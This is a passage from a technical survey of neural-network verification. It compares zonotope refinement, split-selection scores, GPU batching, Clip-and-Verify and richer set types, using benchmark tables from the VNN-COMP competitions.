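Splitting on a neuron separates the inputs less cleanly in deeper layers. In the first hidden layer, the inputs that put a neuron exactly at 0 lie on a plane. In deeper layers, this boundary bends, and the zonotope's formula for the neuron contains error coefficients. To be sound, each side of the split must allow for those errors, as the refinement condition does, so the two sides overlap in a band of inputs.

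Many verifiers choose what to split based on the network's size. According to Ladner and colleagues, PyRAT, a zonotope-based tool from the French institute CEA List, splits inputs on small networks and ReLU neurons on larger ones. In *Hyperplane Input Space Cuts for Neural Network Verification*, Hjort and Rezine (2026) divide the input set along arbitrary hyperplanes instead of splitting a single input dimension.

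### Scoring the candidates

A box may offer hundreds of possible splits, and trying them all would take longer than the proof. Koller and colleagues estimate how much each candidate adds to the size of the output zonotope, and split the one that adds most. They measure size by the F-radius, the square root of the sum of the squares of all entries in the generator matrix:

‖Y‖_F = √(Σᵢⱼ G_y(i, j)²).

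If input i has radius rᵢ, meaning half the width of its range, and a neuron's error interval has radius e, the scores are

rᵢ · ∂‖Y‖_F/∂rᵢ for the input, and e · ∂‖Y‖_F/∂e for the neuron.

The derivative measures how fast the output set grows with the radius. Multiplied by the radius, it estimates how much the set would shrink if that source of width were removed. Backpropagation, the method used to train networks, can compute all these derivatives in one backward pass through the enclosure calculation.

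The older alternative uses the local gradient, which measures how strongly the network's output at the centre of the box responds to each input or error. Like the gradient attack, it can miss effects that occur only away from the centre. For y = ReLU(x − 0.5), the local gradient gives the input a score of 0, although the output varies between 0 and 0.5. The local gradient also does not account for how a split changes the slopes and errors of the enclosure, which is the reason for splitting.

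Koller and colleagues tested both scores with refinement switched on.

| Benchmark and score | Solved | Average subproblems | Most subproblems | Average time | Longest time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, local gradient | 98.4% | 8,580.5 | 430,403 | 1.8 s | 85.2 s |
| ACAS Xu, enclosure gradient | 99.5% | 620.3 | 36,134 | 0.8 s | 15.1 s |
| safeNLP, local gradient | 87.4% | 6,334.1 | 177,123 | 0.4 s | 19.2 s |
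| safeNLP, enclosure gradient | 89.2% | 1,478.1 | 138,367 | 0.3 s | 14.9 s |

On ACAS Xu, the average number of subproblems fell nearly fourteenfold, from 8,581 to 620. A few hard cases account for much of the reduction, and the worst property alone makes up more than a quarter of the local gradient's average. Time fell by a factor of only a little over two, partly because the program handles many subproblems at once, so extra ones add little time until a batch is full.

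The enclosure gradient does not depend on the unsafe set, so it can lead to a poor split. In the running example, the F-radius is 0.83, each input scores 0.41 and the unstable neuron scores 0.08. The program would therefore halve an input, even though splitting the neuron proves the property above with 3 subproblems instead of 11. The inputs score highly because the true output depends on them, but the width this adds to the output set does not block the proof.

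### Many boxes at once

The subproblems in the queue are independent, so a graphics card (GPU) can process them in batches. The program stacks the centres and generator matrices of up to 1,024 boxes and applies each layer's weights to all of them in one operation. Different boxes have different unstable neurons, which would give their matrices different widths. Reserving an error column for every neuron, filled with zeros where the neuron is stable, keeps the widths equal. If a batch exceeds the GPU's memory, the program halves the batch size.

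On a laptop, processing 1,024 boxes at a time on the GPU instead of one at a time on the CPU cut the longest verification time from 40.1 to 6.9 seconds on ACAS Xu and from 14.7 to 1.5 seconds on safeNLP. Koller and colleagues computed these times only on properties that every configuration solved. The change also raised the share of properties solved within the time limit from 95.7% to 99.5% on ACAS Xu and from 83.1% to 89.2% on safeNLP.

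This comparison changes the hardware and the batch size together. In the preprint, Koller and colleagues varied them separately on a server with a much larger GPU. The table gives average times for two of the ACAS Xu properties.

| Hardware | Batch size | First property | Third property |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor | 1 | 11.6 s | 6.5 s |
| Processor | 128 | 3.9 s | 4.8 s |
| Processor | 1,024 | 5.1 s | 5.7 s |
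| GPU | 1 | 37.5 s | 12.4 s |
| GPU | 128 | 3.0 s | 4.4 s |
| GPU | 1,024 | 1.9 s | 1.8 s |

With a batch size of 1, the GPU was two to three times slower than the CPU. Each GPU operation takes a fixed time to start, which probably accounts for most of the running time because the layers of these networks have only 50 neurons. Batching alone made the CPU three times as fast on the first property. With each at its best configuration, the GPU was 2.1 times as fast as the CPU on the first property and 2.7 times as fast on the third. These factors are approximate because the configurations solved different shares of the cases, from 89% to 100%.

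A large batch also needs a long queue of boxes to fill it. The loop starts with one box and can at most double the number in each round, so filling a batch of 1,024 takes at least ten rounds. Properties that need only a few splits therefore gain little from the GPU. MathWorks lists a similar batch size, 1,000, for ACAS Xu in α,β-CROWN, the verifier that combines CROWN's linear bounds with splitting and won the 2026 competition.

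### The cost of one iteration

Koller and colleagues bound the time for one iteration on one box by

O(κq³ + ξpq²),

where ξ is the number of parts that a split produces and p the number of rows in the unsafe set. The first term is the cost already given for one pass through κ layers with q generators at the output. The second covers splitting and shrinking the boxes, since the bounding rule visits every row and coefficient and, computed directly, adds up the other coefficients each time. Testing the enclosure and trying the corners take less time than these two steps.

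The cubic term overestimates the work for many networks. A layer with 200 inputs and 200 outputs needs 200 × 200 × q multiplications to transform q generators. For the digit classifier, where q reaches 1,984, that is about 79 million, while q³ is almost a hundred times as large. However, the formula includes only one enclosure per iteration. Refining each part up to eight times requires more, which would raise the first term to about 8ξκq³ in the worst case.

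The formula gives no limit on the number of iterations, which can grow exponentially with the number of inputs or unstable neurons.

### Whether the loop always ends

Koller and colleagues prove that refinement never changes the verdict, but they don't prove that the loop reaches one. Even with exact arithmetic and unlimited time, whether it does depends on how the program splits.

If the loop splits only inputs, and keeps halving every dimension, it ends whenever the network is safe. The true outputs form a closed, bounded set that doesn't touch the unsafe set, so every output violates at least one of the unsafe set's inequalities by at least some fixed margin. The enclosures shrink with the boxes, and once they are small compared with that margin, step 4 succeeds on all of them.

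The loop also ends if the network is unsafe and the unsafe inputs include a ball, however small. Refinement never discards an unsafe input, so some box always contains the centre of the ball. After enough halvings, that box lies entirely inside the ball, and any candidate taken from it is a counterexample.

The loop can run forever when the unsafe inputs form a set with no thickness. One example is the network y = x₁ + x₂ with both inputs between −1 and 1, where the forbidden output is exactly 0, written as y ≤ 0 and −y ≤ 0. The corner search tries the smallest and largest sums, −2 and 2, and neither is 0. Refinement can't shrink the original square, but after the range of x₁ is split in half, it reduces each part to a square half as wide, where the two corners give −1 and 1. The same thing happens in every smaller square, so the candidates' outputs approach 0 without reaching it, even though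 the input (0, 0) is a counterexample. Testing the centre of each box as well would find it immediately.

Neuron splits raise a different problem, because the program stores only bounds. Splitting h₂ at 0 in the running example divides the coefficient square along its diagonal, into β₁ + β₂ ≥ 0 and β₁ + β₂ ≤ 0. The smallest box around either triangle is the whole square. If the program queues only these boxes, both new subproblems are identical to the old one, and it could keep splitting the same neuron, doubling the queue each time.

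Applying the unsafe set's condition before drawing the boxes helps in part. For sums of 2.05 or more, the quick bounding rule reduces the "off" side to β₁ between 0.4 and 1 and β₂ between −1 and −0.4. On the "on" side, it gives the same box as refinement without the split.

The score happens to select an input in this example, which avoids the problem, but it isn't guaranteed to do so every time. According to Ladner and colleagues, the version of CORA (the Munich group's toolbox, which contains the program) entered in the 2026 competition splits inputs and neurons simultaneously. Because it halves an input each time, the boxes keep shrinking.

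A verifier can also store which side of each split neuron a subproblem is on. Each path then has at most N splits, where N is the number of ReLU neurons, so there are at most 2^N final subproblems. In each of these, every ReLU neuron is fixed to one side, so a linear program can decide whether the network reaches the unsafe set. Storing the sides would take little memory, at most 300 entries per subproblem for an ACAS Xu network. Most of the computation would go into the linear programs, which Koller and colleagues designed their method to avoid. α,β-CROWN does carry the constraints from its neuron splits into later bound calculations, handling them on the GPU as part of its linear bounds.

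## What refinement saves, and how rival methods compare

Refinement adds as many as eight passes through the network for each part of a split, so it helps only if it removes more work than it adds. Koller and colleagues measured this by running their program with and without refinement on eight benchmarks from VNN-COMP 2024. Other groups make much the same cut with different methods. One of these, Clip-and-Verify, is part of α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won the competition in 2025 and 2026.

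### With and without refinement

Each pair of numbers in the table gives the result without refinement, then with it. A single number means nothing changed. The subproblem counts and times cover only properties that both versions solved, so the counts differ slightly from those in the comparison of splitting scores.

| Benchmark | Subject | Average subproblems | Average time (s) | Longest time (s) | Proofs | Counter-examples |
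|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | collision avoidance | 1,611 → 652 | 0.7 → 0.8 | 32.5 → 15.1 | 138 | 47 |
| collins-rul-cnn | maintenance | 3.5 → 1.5 | 8.6 → 0.1 | 241.7 → 0.3 | 30 | 32 |
| cora | images | 3.5 → 1 | 4.9 → 0.1 | 27.2 → 0.2 | 18 | 54 → 128 |
| dist-shift | detecting shifted data | 64.8 → 6.4 | 0.6 → 0.2 | 13.6 → 4.9 | 63 | 8 |
| linearizenn | aircraft taxiing | 38.0 → 31.5 | 0.4 → 0.7 | 1.2 → 1.8 | 59 | 1 |
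| metaroom | images | 18.8 → 18.5 | 7.6 → 1.1 | 149.5 → 1.9 | 90 | 3 → 7 |
| safeNLP | sentences | 4,402 → 1,529 | 1.6 → 0.3 | 19.9 → 12.4 | 298 → 311 | 575 → 652 |
| tllverifybench | lattice networks | 117.6 → 110.8 | 18.7 → 36.1 | 185.4 → 368.6 | 15 | 17 |

Refinement reduced the average number of subproblems on every benchmark. The reduction ranged from under 2% on metaroom to 90% on dist-shift. But verification took longer on ACAS Xu, linearizenn and tllverifybench, whose networks have only five, four and two inputs. With so few inputs, halving their ranges already shrinks the boxes quickly, so refinement can save little more. On tllverifybench it removed 6% of the subproblems but nearly doubled the time.

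The ACAS Xu averages combine two opposite effects. Most of these properties are easy, and the extra passes waste time on them. On the hardest property, refinement cut the time by more than half, from 32.5 to 15.1 seconds. The hard properties matter more to someone who has to verify a whole list within a time limit.

With many inputs, the savings can be large. The longest run on collins-rul-cnn fell from four minutes to 0.3 seconds. Its slowest single iteration also fell, from 2,459 milliseconds to 87, because the program had far fewer boxes to process at once. On ACAS Xu, however, the slowest iteration slowed from 119 to 303 milliseconds.

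Running time is a safer measure than the subproblem counts, which seem to leave out part of the work. On cora without refinement, the average run took 4.9 seconds for 3.5 subproblems, or 1.4 seconds each, yet the slowest iteration took only 0.38 seconds. Start-up time can't explain the gap, since whole runs with refinement took about 0.1 seconds. The count of exactly one subproblem with refinement is also odd, because the published procedure treats the first box identically with refinement on or off. A property that needs one subproblem in one version should therefore need one in the other. Perhaps the program doesn't count parts that it settles during refinement, before they reach the queue.

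The last two columns matter most to anyone who wants proofs. Refinement let the program solve 168 more properties across the eight benchmarks, but it solved 155 of these by finding counterexamples. The number of proofs rose only on safeNLP, by 13. On cora, the share of properties solved rose from 40.0% to 81.1% with no additional proofs.

Refinement shrinks the box around the unsafe inputs and redraws the lines through the activation functions, so the next corner the program tries is a better guess at a counterexample. But a stronger attack at the start might have found many of the same counterexamples without refinement. α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and Marabou each found 134 on cora in the 2024 competition. Koller and colleagues didn't test a stronger initial attack, so we can't tell how much of the increase in counterexamples required refinement.

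### Beside the 2024 field

Koller and colleagues also compared the results of their program, part of the CORA toolbox, with those published for the five leading tools from 2024. CORA matched the best result on collins-rul-cnn, dist-shift, linearizenn and tllverifybench. The table shows results for the other four benchmarks, with the number of proofs before the plus sign and the number of counterexamples after it. The cora benchmark shares only its name with the toolbox.

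| Tool | ACAS Xu | cora | metaroom | safeNLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORA, with refinement | 138 + 47 | 18 + 128 | 90 + 7 | 311 + 652 |
| α,β-CROWN | 139 + 47 | 24 + 134 | 91 + 7 | 421 + 659 |
| NeuralSAT | 138 + 46 | 23 + 134 | 91 + 7 | 327 + 650 |
| PyRAT | 137 + 47 | 22 + 128 | 91 + 6 | 277 + 586 |
| Marabou | 134 + 45 | 22 + 134 | 46 + 7 | 300 + 375 |
| nnenum | 139 + 46 | 20 + 6 | 44 + 2 | 321 + 642 |

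CORA finds nearly as many counterexamples as the best tool, but it is weaker at proving properties. It left 117 safeNLP properties undecided, and α,β-CROWN proved 110 of them. On the cora benchmark, CORA proved the fewest properties of all six tools.

Refinement seems to improve on zonotopes alone. The program solved 963 safeNLP properties with refinement and 873 without it. Without refinement, it did about as well as PyRAT, which also uses zonotopes and solved 863.

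Each side had an advantage in this comparison. Koller and colleagues used a laptop whose graphics card has 8 gigabytes of memory, while the competition's GPU servers have 24. But they ran their tests after the competition, on benchmarks they chose. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that entrants, by contrast, had to fix their tools' parameters before the organisers published the final test sets.

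How CORA compares with other verifiers depends on the choice of benchmarks. CORA also entered the 2024 competition, and Zhou and colleagues reprint some of its results. It proved 134 of the ACAS Xu properties there, four fewer than in the later laptop test. The laptop test did not include nn4sys, a benchmark of networks for computer systems. In the competition, CORA proved 2 nn4sys properties and α,β-CROWN proved 194.

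### Preimage bounding

The preimage of a set of outputs is the set of inputs that the network maps into it. The condition Cβ ≤ d describes an enclosure of the unsafe set's preimage. Researchers were computing such enclosures before Koller and colleagues did so with zonotopes. Kotha, Brix and colleagues published a well-known method in 2023, based on CROWN's linear bounds.

The idea is to put a price on leaving the preimage. Take the running example with sums y₁ + y₂ of 2.05 or more forbidden, and suppose we want a lower limit on β₁ among the unsafe inputs. Back-substitution gives y₁ + y₂ ≤ 1.5 + 0.75β₁ − 0.25β₂. Every unsafe input therefore satisfies r ≥ 0, where

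r = 0.75β₁ − 0.25β₂ − 0.55.

For any price γ ≥ 0, subtracting γr can only lower the value at an unsafe input, so

β₁ ≥ β₁ − γr.

The right-hand side is linear, so its minimum over the cube is easy to compute. With γ = 4/3, β₁ cancels and leaves 0.73 + β₂/3, which is at least 0.4. So every unsafe input has β₁ ≥ 0.4, the same limit the first pass of refinement gave.

The agreement is no accident. When a single inequality cuts the range of coefficient j, the best price is always 1/|Cⱼ|, which makes that coefficient cancel, and what remains is the quick bounding rule. The price method gains something when there are several inequalities, because it can charge for all of them together. The quick rule finds no cut in the pair β₁ + β₂ ≤ 0 and β₁ − β₂ ≤ 0. Charging ½ for each gives

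β₁ ≤ β₁ − ½(β₁ + β₂) − ½(β₁ − β₂) = 0.

Good Lagrange multipliers are hard to find. Koller and colleagues say that earlier methods solve many linear programs, one for each constraint or dimension, while their own procedure handles all of them at once. That description is a little unfair to Kotha and colleagues, who designed their method to run on a GPU without a linear-programming solver. Their method adjusts the multipliers step by step, along with the slopes of the lines under each ReLU, and also uses the output constraint to tighten the bounds on hidden neurons. This search still takes many steps, whereas the quick rule is a single formula.

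Preimages are useful for more than speeding up a proof. An engineer may want to know which states of a vehicle lead to a collision. In 2024, Zhang, Wang and Kwiatkowska computed an under-approximation of the preimage instead of an over-approximation, so it contains only inputs that certainly lead to the chosen outputs. If those outputs are unsafe, a verifier still can't discard the inputs outside the under-approximation, since some of them may also be unsafe. But every point inside it is a counterexample, and its volume is a lower bound on how much of the input set is unsafe.

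Zhou and colleagues point out that Bak and colleagues contracted a zonotope with one output inequality even earlier, in 2020, in work behind the verifier nnenum.

### Clip-and-Verify

Clip-and-Verify is the closest rival to zonotope refinement, because it applies the same bounding rule to the linear bounds that CROWN produces. Let the input box have centre x̂ and half-widths ε, and write the property as f(x) ≥ 0. Back-substitution gives a linear lower bound a·x + c ≤ f(x). An input can violate the property only if this lower bound is negative there, so the verifier keeps the inputs with a·x + c ≤ 0. In terms of coefficients between −1 and 1, the two conditions are

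zonotope: (A G_in)β ≤ b − A c_y + |A G_err| **1**

linear bound: (a∘ε)·β ≤ −c − a·x̂,

where ∘ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Both have the form Cβ ≤ d, and from there the rule for shrinking the box is identical.

The zonotope condition and the linear bound differ in how they account for approximation errors. The zonotope condition adds them as a separate term, while the linear bound already includes them in c. Back-substitution can also use whichever lower line for each neuron suits the inequality being checked. For forbidden sums of 2.05 or more in the running example, the two conditions are the same. For the property that forbids y₂ ≤ −¼, the lower line with slope 0 gives y₂ ≥ 0, which proves the property without the refinement that the zonotope needed.

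Zhou and colleagues also found that it is better to split a box before cutting it, as Koller and colleagues do. Suppose the condition is β₁ + β₂ ≤ 0. The rule cuts nothing from the full square, because β₁ could be 1 if β₂ is −1. If the verifier first halves the square at β₁ = 0, the part with positive β₁ must have β₂ ≤ 0, so the rule removes half of that part. Both parts can use the inequality computed for the original box, so splitting first requires no extra pass through the network.

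After a cut, Koller and colleagues send the smaller set through the whole network again. Zhou and colleagues usually keep the linear formulas already computed for the hidden neurons and compute only each formula's new minimum and maximum over the smaller box. For a network with three hidden layers of 4,096, 2,048 and 100 neurons, they report that this takes about 0.3 seconds, compared with 10 seconds for recomputing all the bounds. In the first hidden layer, the new bounds are as tight as those from a full pass because the formulas there are exact. In deeper layers they are looser, because the old formulas still include the larger errors from the original box.

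### Tightening hidden neurons directly

Complete clipping, which bounds each hidden neuron under the slanted cut, uses the same kind of price. Zhou and colleagues illustrate it with a small network whose inputs are x₁ between −1 and 2 and x₂ between −2 and 1. The hidden neurons receive

z₁ = x₁ − 7x₂ + 6 and z₂ = 5x₁ − x₂ − 7,

the output is ReLU(z₁) − ReLU(z₂), and the property requires that it never be negative. Over the whole box, z₂ can reach 5. Suppose the verifier has split on the first neuron and is looking at the side where it is off, so z₁ ≤ 0.

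The box rule uses this inequality to reduce the ranges to x₁ ≤ 1 and x₂ ≥ 5/7. Over the smaller box, z₂ is at most −2.71.

Complete clipping instead uses a penalty λ ≥ 0 for violating z₁ ≤ 0, and maximizes z₂ − λz₁ over the original box. This maximum is an upper bound on z₂ on this side, because z₁ ≤ 0 there and so z₂ ≤ z₂ − λz₁. The bound is piecewise linear in λ, and its slope changes only where the coefficient of an input passes through zero, at λ = 1/7 for x₂ and λ = 5 for x₁.

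| Price λ | Upper bound on z₂ |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5 |
| 1/7 | 1.86 |
| 5 | −3 |
| 6 | −1 |

The lowest point is −3, at λ = 5. This is the exact maximum, which z₂ reaches at the input (1, 1). Since z₂ is negative on this side of the split, both neurons are off, the output is 0 and the property holds there. (It fails on the other side. At the input (2, 1), the output is −1.)

The smaller box also proves the property in this example if the slope of the first neuron's lower line is set to 0, which gives a lower bound of 0 on the output. Zhou and colleagues present the smaller box as insufficient only because they fix that slope at 1, which gives a bound of −2. The example does show that complete clipping gives the tighter bound on z₂.

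In the Lagrange multiplier method, every multiplier λ ≥ 0 gives a valid bound, so a poor choice makes the result looser but never wrong. With several inequalities, Zhou and colleagues therefore make only one pass through the multipliers and accept the resulting bound. On a hard ACAS Xu case, a round of this took 0.0028 seconds, with a mean error of 0.00085. Gurobi, a commercial solver for linear programs, took 2.5 seconds to find the exact answers. The ratio of these times is close to the factor of about 800 that Koller and colleagues measured between exact linear programs and their own quick rule. Zhou and colleagues also tried PDLP, Google's solver for very large linear programs. When they stopped it after 20 steps, it had no usable bound in 38% of cases.

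### What clipping saves

Zhou and colleagues added their method to α,β-CROWN and tested it on three benchmarks where the verifier splits inputs, including lsnc, which concerns the stability of controllers. Each table cell gives the number of subproblems and the time. The ACAS Xu rows separate the two hardest cases that the method proved, numbers 65 and 73, from the rest.

| Properties | No clipping | Smaller box | Smaller box and hidden bounds |
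|---|---|---|---|
| lsnc, total | 142.3 million, 115 s | 66.4 million, 98 s | 5.3 million, 84 s |
| nn4sys, total | 4.4 million, 1,581 s | 2.3 million, 1,166 s | 2.1 million, 2,846 s |
| ACAS Xu, average of easier cases | 12,615, 1.03 s | 6,468, 1.03 s | 6,350, 1.10 s |
| ACAS Xu, case 73 | 5.5 million, 19.2 s | 229,755, 2.6 s | 112,431, 3.6 s |
| ACAS Xu, case 65 | not proved | 1.4 million, 7.7 s | 531,381, 6.9 s |

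Refinement that tightens the hidden bounds reduced the number of subproblems on lsnc by 96%, but it reduced the time by only 27% because each subproblem took longer. On nn4sys, it halved the number of subproblems but increased the time by 80%. Shrinking the box without tightening the hidden bounds eliminates fewer subproblems, but it reduced the total time on all three benchmarks.

The ACAS Xu results agree well with those of Koller and colleagues. On the easier cases, clipping halved the number of subproblems but saved no time. On case 73 it reduced the time from 19.2 to 2.6 seconds, and it made it possible to prove case 65, which had failed without it. Zhou and colleagues also report that the total time for ACAS Xu fell from 281 to 150 seconds. Judging by the individual times, 120 of those 281 seconds were probably the time limit on case 65, so the saving on properties that both versions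 proved was only about a tenth.

That proof is also the only one that clipping added on these three benchmarks. Clipping helped more on much harder problems, which require proving that a neural controller stabilises a system from every state in a large region. These proofs use a Lyapunov function, a quantity like energy that must decrease as the system moves. For a simplified two-dimensional drone, α,β-CROWN without clipping failed to finish within three days. It finished in 58 hours when clipping shrank the box, and in 22 hours, with 1.1 billion subproblems, when clipping also tightened the hidden bounds. For a larger region, only the version with tighter hidden bounds finished, in 29 hours.

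On image classifiers, α,β-CROWN splits neurons instead of inputs. Each split adds a linear inequality, so subproblems deeper in the search have more of them. Complete clipping uses all of these inequalities to tighten the bounds on hidden neurons, and on these classifiers it does increase the number of properties proved.

| Benchmark | Without clipping | With clipping | Most that any tool could prove |
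|---|---|---|---|
| oval22 | 25 | 27 | 29 |
| cifar10-resnet | 63 | 64 | 72 |
| cifar100 | 121 | 131 | 168 |
| tinyimagenet | 138 | 144 | 157 |

Both versions in this table also use BICCOS, which uses subproblems the verifier has already settled to derive extra constraints linking several neurons. Zhou and colleagues also tested a small vision transformer with about 76,000 parameters. The share of its properties proved rose from 59% to 61%, and the average time fell from 22 to 11 seconds.

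For one colour-image network, these gains depended on tightening only some of the neurons. Zhou and colleagues varied how many they tightened per layer, choosing those whose looseness seemed to affect the output most. With none tightened, the verifier proved 84 properties in 4.2 seconds on average. With 20 per layer, it proved 86 in about the same time. With all of them, the number of subproblems fell by more than two-thirds, but the average time nearly doubled to 8.2 seconds and the verifier proved 85 properties. On lsnc, tightening every neuron worked best.

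Shrinking the box often has little effect when the input has many dimensions. Bounding the hidden neurons directly avoids this weakness. CORA's refinement uses only the box, which may be one reason it added no proofs on the image benchmarks.

### The competition in 2025 and 2026

Competition entries were using both methods by 2025. Kaulen and colleagues list input refinement among the techniques in CORA's entry and Clip-and-Verify as new in α,β-CROWN's. The table shows how the leading tools placed in 2025 and 2026. The 2026 places come from Ladner and colleagues.

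| Tool | Main approach | 2025, of 7 | 2026, of 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | linear bounds with splitting | 1 | 1 |
| PyRAT | zonotopes with splitting | 3 | 3 |
| NeuralSAT | clause learning from logic solvers | 2 | 4 |
| NNV | star sets, a relative of zonotopes | 5 | 5 |
| CORA | zonotopes with refinement and splitting | 4 | 6 |

A newcomer, vibecheck, took second place in 2026. CORA lost one place to vibecheck and another to NNV, which it had beaten the year before. PyRAT, the highest-placed tool built on zonotopes, overtook NeuralSAT and stayed third. Between the two years, PyRAT also moved from a CPU-only server to one with a GPU, which may have helped.

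These places measure breadth as well as precision. Each benchmark is worth up to 100 points, scaled so that the best tool on it gets 100, and a tool that sits one out gets nothing for it. In 2025 there were 25 benchmarks. α,β-CROWN and PyRAT entered all of them and NeuralSAT entered all 16 in the regular track, but CORA entered only nine:

- ACAS Xu, nn4sys and tllverifybench
- the image benchmarks cora, cifar100 and tinyimagenet
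- collins-rul-cnn, dist-shift and safeNLP

It still finished ahead of NNV, which entered 19.

In both years a correct answer counted the same whether it took a second or the whole time limit, so refinement could raise a score only by solving more properties. If we score the eight benchmarks that Koller and colleagues tested this way, taking α,β-CROWN's 2024 results as the best, refinement would be worth about 47 points on cora, 8 on safeNLP, 4 on metaroom and none on the other five. Those five include collins-rul-cnn, where refinement made the average run dozens of times faster.

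α,β-CROWN and CORA, which placed first and fourth in 2025, both cut the input box with output constraints, so the cut alone can't explain the gap between them. α,β-CROWN also tunes its lower lines for each property, adds constraints that link several neurons, uses an exact solver on some smaller networks, and supports many more kinds of network. Any of these differences could account for the proofs that CORA misses on the safeNLP and cora benchmarks, and only a test that adds them to CORA one at a time would show which matters most.

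## Tighter kinds of set and when they are worth the cost

Splitting and refinement tighten an enclosure by shrinking the input set. A verifier can also keep the same input set and describe each layer with a shape that fits better. The main candidates change the rules for a zonotope's coefficients. A constrained zonotope adds linear conditions on the coefficients, a polynomial zonotope allows products and powers of them, and a hybrid zonotope restricts some of them to −1 or 1.

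### One neuron, four enclosures

Take a single ReLU neuron whose input z lies between −1 and 1, and write z = β. The pairs (z, y) that the neuron can produce form a bent line from (−1, 0) to (0, 0) and on to (1, 1). The usual zonotope encloses this line with

y = ¼ + ½β + ¼η,

where η is the error coefficient. On the bent line, η always equals 2|β| − 1, which traces a V inside the square of possible values of β and η. The zonotope admits the whole square.

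A constrained zonotope uses the same formula but adds the conditions η ≥ 2β − 1 and η ≥ −2β − 1. These keep only the points on or above the V, which shrinks the enclosure to the triangle between the bent line and its chord.

A polynomial zonotope can follow the bend with a curve:

y = 1/16 + ½β + ½β² + (1/16)η.

Its error interval is ⅛ wide, a quarter of the zonotope's.

A hybrid zonotope treats the neuron as a switch. Let z = p − n and y = p, where p and n lie between 0 and 1, and add a coefficient δ that must be either −1 or 1, with

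p ≤ (1 + δ)/2 and n ≤ (1 − δ)/2.

If δ = 1, then n is 0 and y = z. If δ = −1, then p and y are both 0. Together, these cases give exactly the bent line. If δ can take any value from −1 to 1, the conditions only require p + n ≤ 1, which gives the triangle again.

| Set | Area of the enclosure | Lowest y | Highest y when z = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zonotope | 1 | −½ | ½ |
| Constrained zonotope | ½ | 0 | ½ |
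| Polynomial zonotope | ¼ | −⅛ | ⅛ |
| Hybrid zonotope | 0 | 0 | 0 |

### Constrained zonotopes and star sets

Zhang and Xu, in *Reachability Analysis and Safety Verification of Neural Feedback Systems via Hybrid Zonotopes*, define a constrained zonotope as

{c + Gβ : β ∈ [−1, 1]^q, Fβ = g},

where F and g hold the conditions. Inequalities fit this form with the help of an extra coefficient. For example, η ≥ 2β − 1 becomes η − 2β = 1 + 2s, with s between −1 and 1. A star set keeps the inequalities as they are:

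{c + Vα : Pα ≤ q}.

Both forms can describe any bounded convex shape with flat sides, so the choice between them mostly depends on convenience. A linear layer multiplies c and the generators by its weights and does not change the conditions, so the coefficients still link outputs to inputs.

Unlike ordinary zonotopes, these sets can also be cut exactly. In the running example, adding the inequality β₁ + β₂ ≥ 0 to the hidden set gives exactly the triangle of true outputs, which has half the area of the zonotope around it. The inputs that turn the unstable neuron off add no points to the triangle, because their outputs all lie on its base.

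Usually the two sides of a cut don't combine into one convex shape. The verifier can then either enclose them together, using the triangle for each neuron, or follow them as two separate star sets. Following them separately is exact for ReLU networks, but each unstable neuron may double the number of sets.

Testing whether a constrained zonotope or a star set intersects an unsafe polytope takes one linear program, which checks for coefficients that satisfy both the set's conditions and the polytope's inequalities. The answer is exact even when the polytope has several inequalities. Finding each neuron's range takes two more linear programs, whereas a zonotope needs only a sum of absolute values. A network with 300 neurons may need 600 linear programs before the final test.

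The verifiers nnenum and NNV use star sets. In the 2024 competition, nnenum proved as many properties as α,β-CROWN on the five-input ACAS Xu networks, but only about half as many on the metaroom images. Speed also depends on implementation. The *ARCH-COMP24 Category Report* (2024) lists NNV among the tools that ran up to ten times as fast on a control benchmark as they had the year before.

### Polynomial zonotopes

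A polynomial zonotope has two groups of coefficients. Those in the first group, α₁ to α_p, may appear multiplied together or raised to powers, and those in the second group, β₁ to β_q, appear only on their own:

c + Σᵢ (α₁^E₁ᵢ · … · α_p^E_pᵢ) gᵢ + Σⱼ βⱼ g′ⱼ.

The entries of the matrix E are whole-number exponents, and gᵢ and g′ⱼ are generators. The set can be curved and non-convex. Sums, products, linear maps and other polynomial functions of such sets can be computed exactly. A sigmoid is not a polynomial, and *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) proves that no polynomial zonotope of any degree can equal the sigmoid's graph.

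The exact safety test requires minimizing a polynomial over a cube, which is NP-hard even at degree two. Verifiers therefore usually enclose the final set in an ordinary zonotope. If the result is too loose, they split the set and enclose each piece. Enclosing the set can lose the precision gained from its curved shape. In the one-neuron example, β² lies between 0 and 1, so the enclosure replaces it with ½ + ½η₂. The result is the old zonotope's formula with an additional error of width ⅛. The curve helps only if squared terms cancel or combine in later layers before the enclosure, or if the verifier bounds the polynomial more carefully.

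Analog chips compute with currents instead of digital numbers, and small variations in manufacturing change their weights. Every layer then multiplies uncertain weights by uncertain values. Abu-Haeyeh, Ladner and colleagues (2026) found that two transistor parameters explain most of the change in their circuit. They fit each of its 64 possible weights with a cubic polynomial in those two parameters, plus a small noise term. The same two parameters affect all the weights, and a polynomial zonotope keeps that dependence.

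The table compares the time for 1,000 circuit simulations of one input with the time for one set-based calculation. Verified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the modelled circuit provably classifies correctly whenever both parameters are within one or three standard deviations of their nominal values.

| Task | Simulation | Set-based | Accuracy without variation | Verified, 1σ | Verified, 3σ |
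|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 1.5 h | 9.5 s | 98% | 96% | 27% |
| Iris flowers | 14 min | 1.2 s | 92% | 88% | 48% |
| Digits | 8.2 h | 1.8 s | 87% | 78% | 59% |
| Digits, convolutional | 23.4 h | 3.4 s | 93% | 81% | 28% |

The set-based times exclude the one-time fitting of the polynomials, which took 12 minutes. The two methods also ran on different computers, though the set-based method had the weaker one. More importantly, the 3σ enclosures contained only 97.8% to 99.5% of the simulated outputs. The proofs therefore apply to the fitted model, and a real chip may fall outside it.

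### Hybrid zonotopes

A hybrid zonotope is a constrained zonotope in which k coefficients may only be −1 or 1. Each setting of those k coefficients gives an ordinary constrained zonotope, so the set is a union of up to 2^k of them. It represents the outputs of a ReLU network exactly, without listing the pieces.

To check whether such a set meets an unsafe one, Zhang and Xu look for coefficients that give the same point in both. Among all solutions, they minimise the largest absolute value of any continuous coefficient. The sets meet exactly when this minimum is at most 1, because larger values aren't permitted. Finding the minimum requires solving a mixed-integer linear program, which is NP-hard, although commercial solvers often handle moderate cases well.

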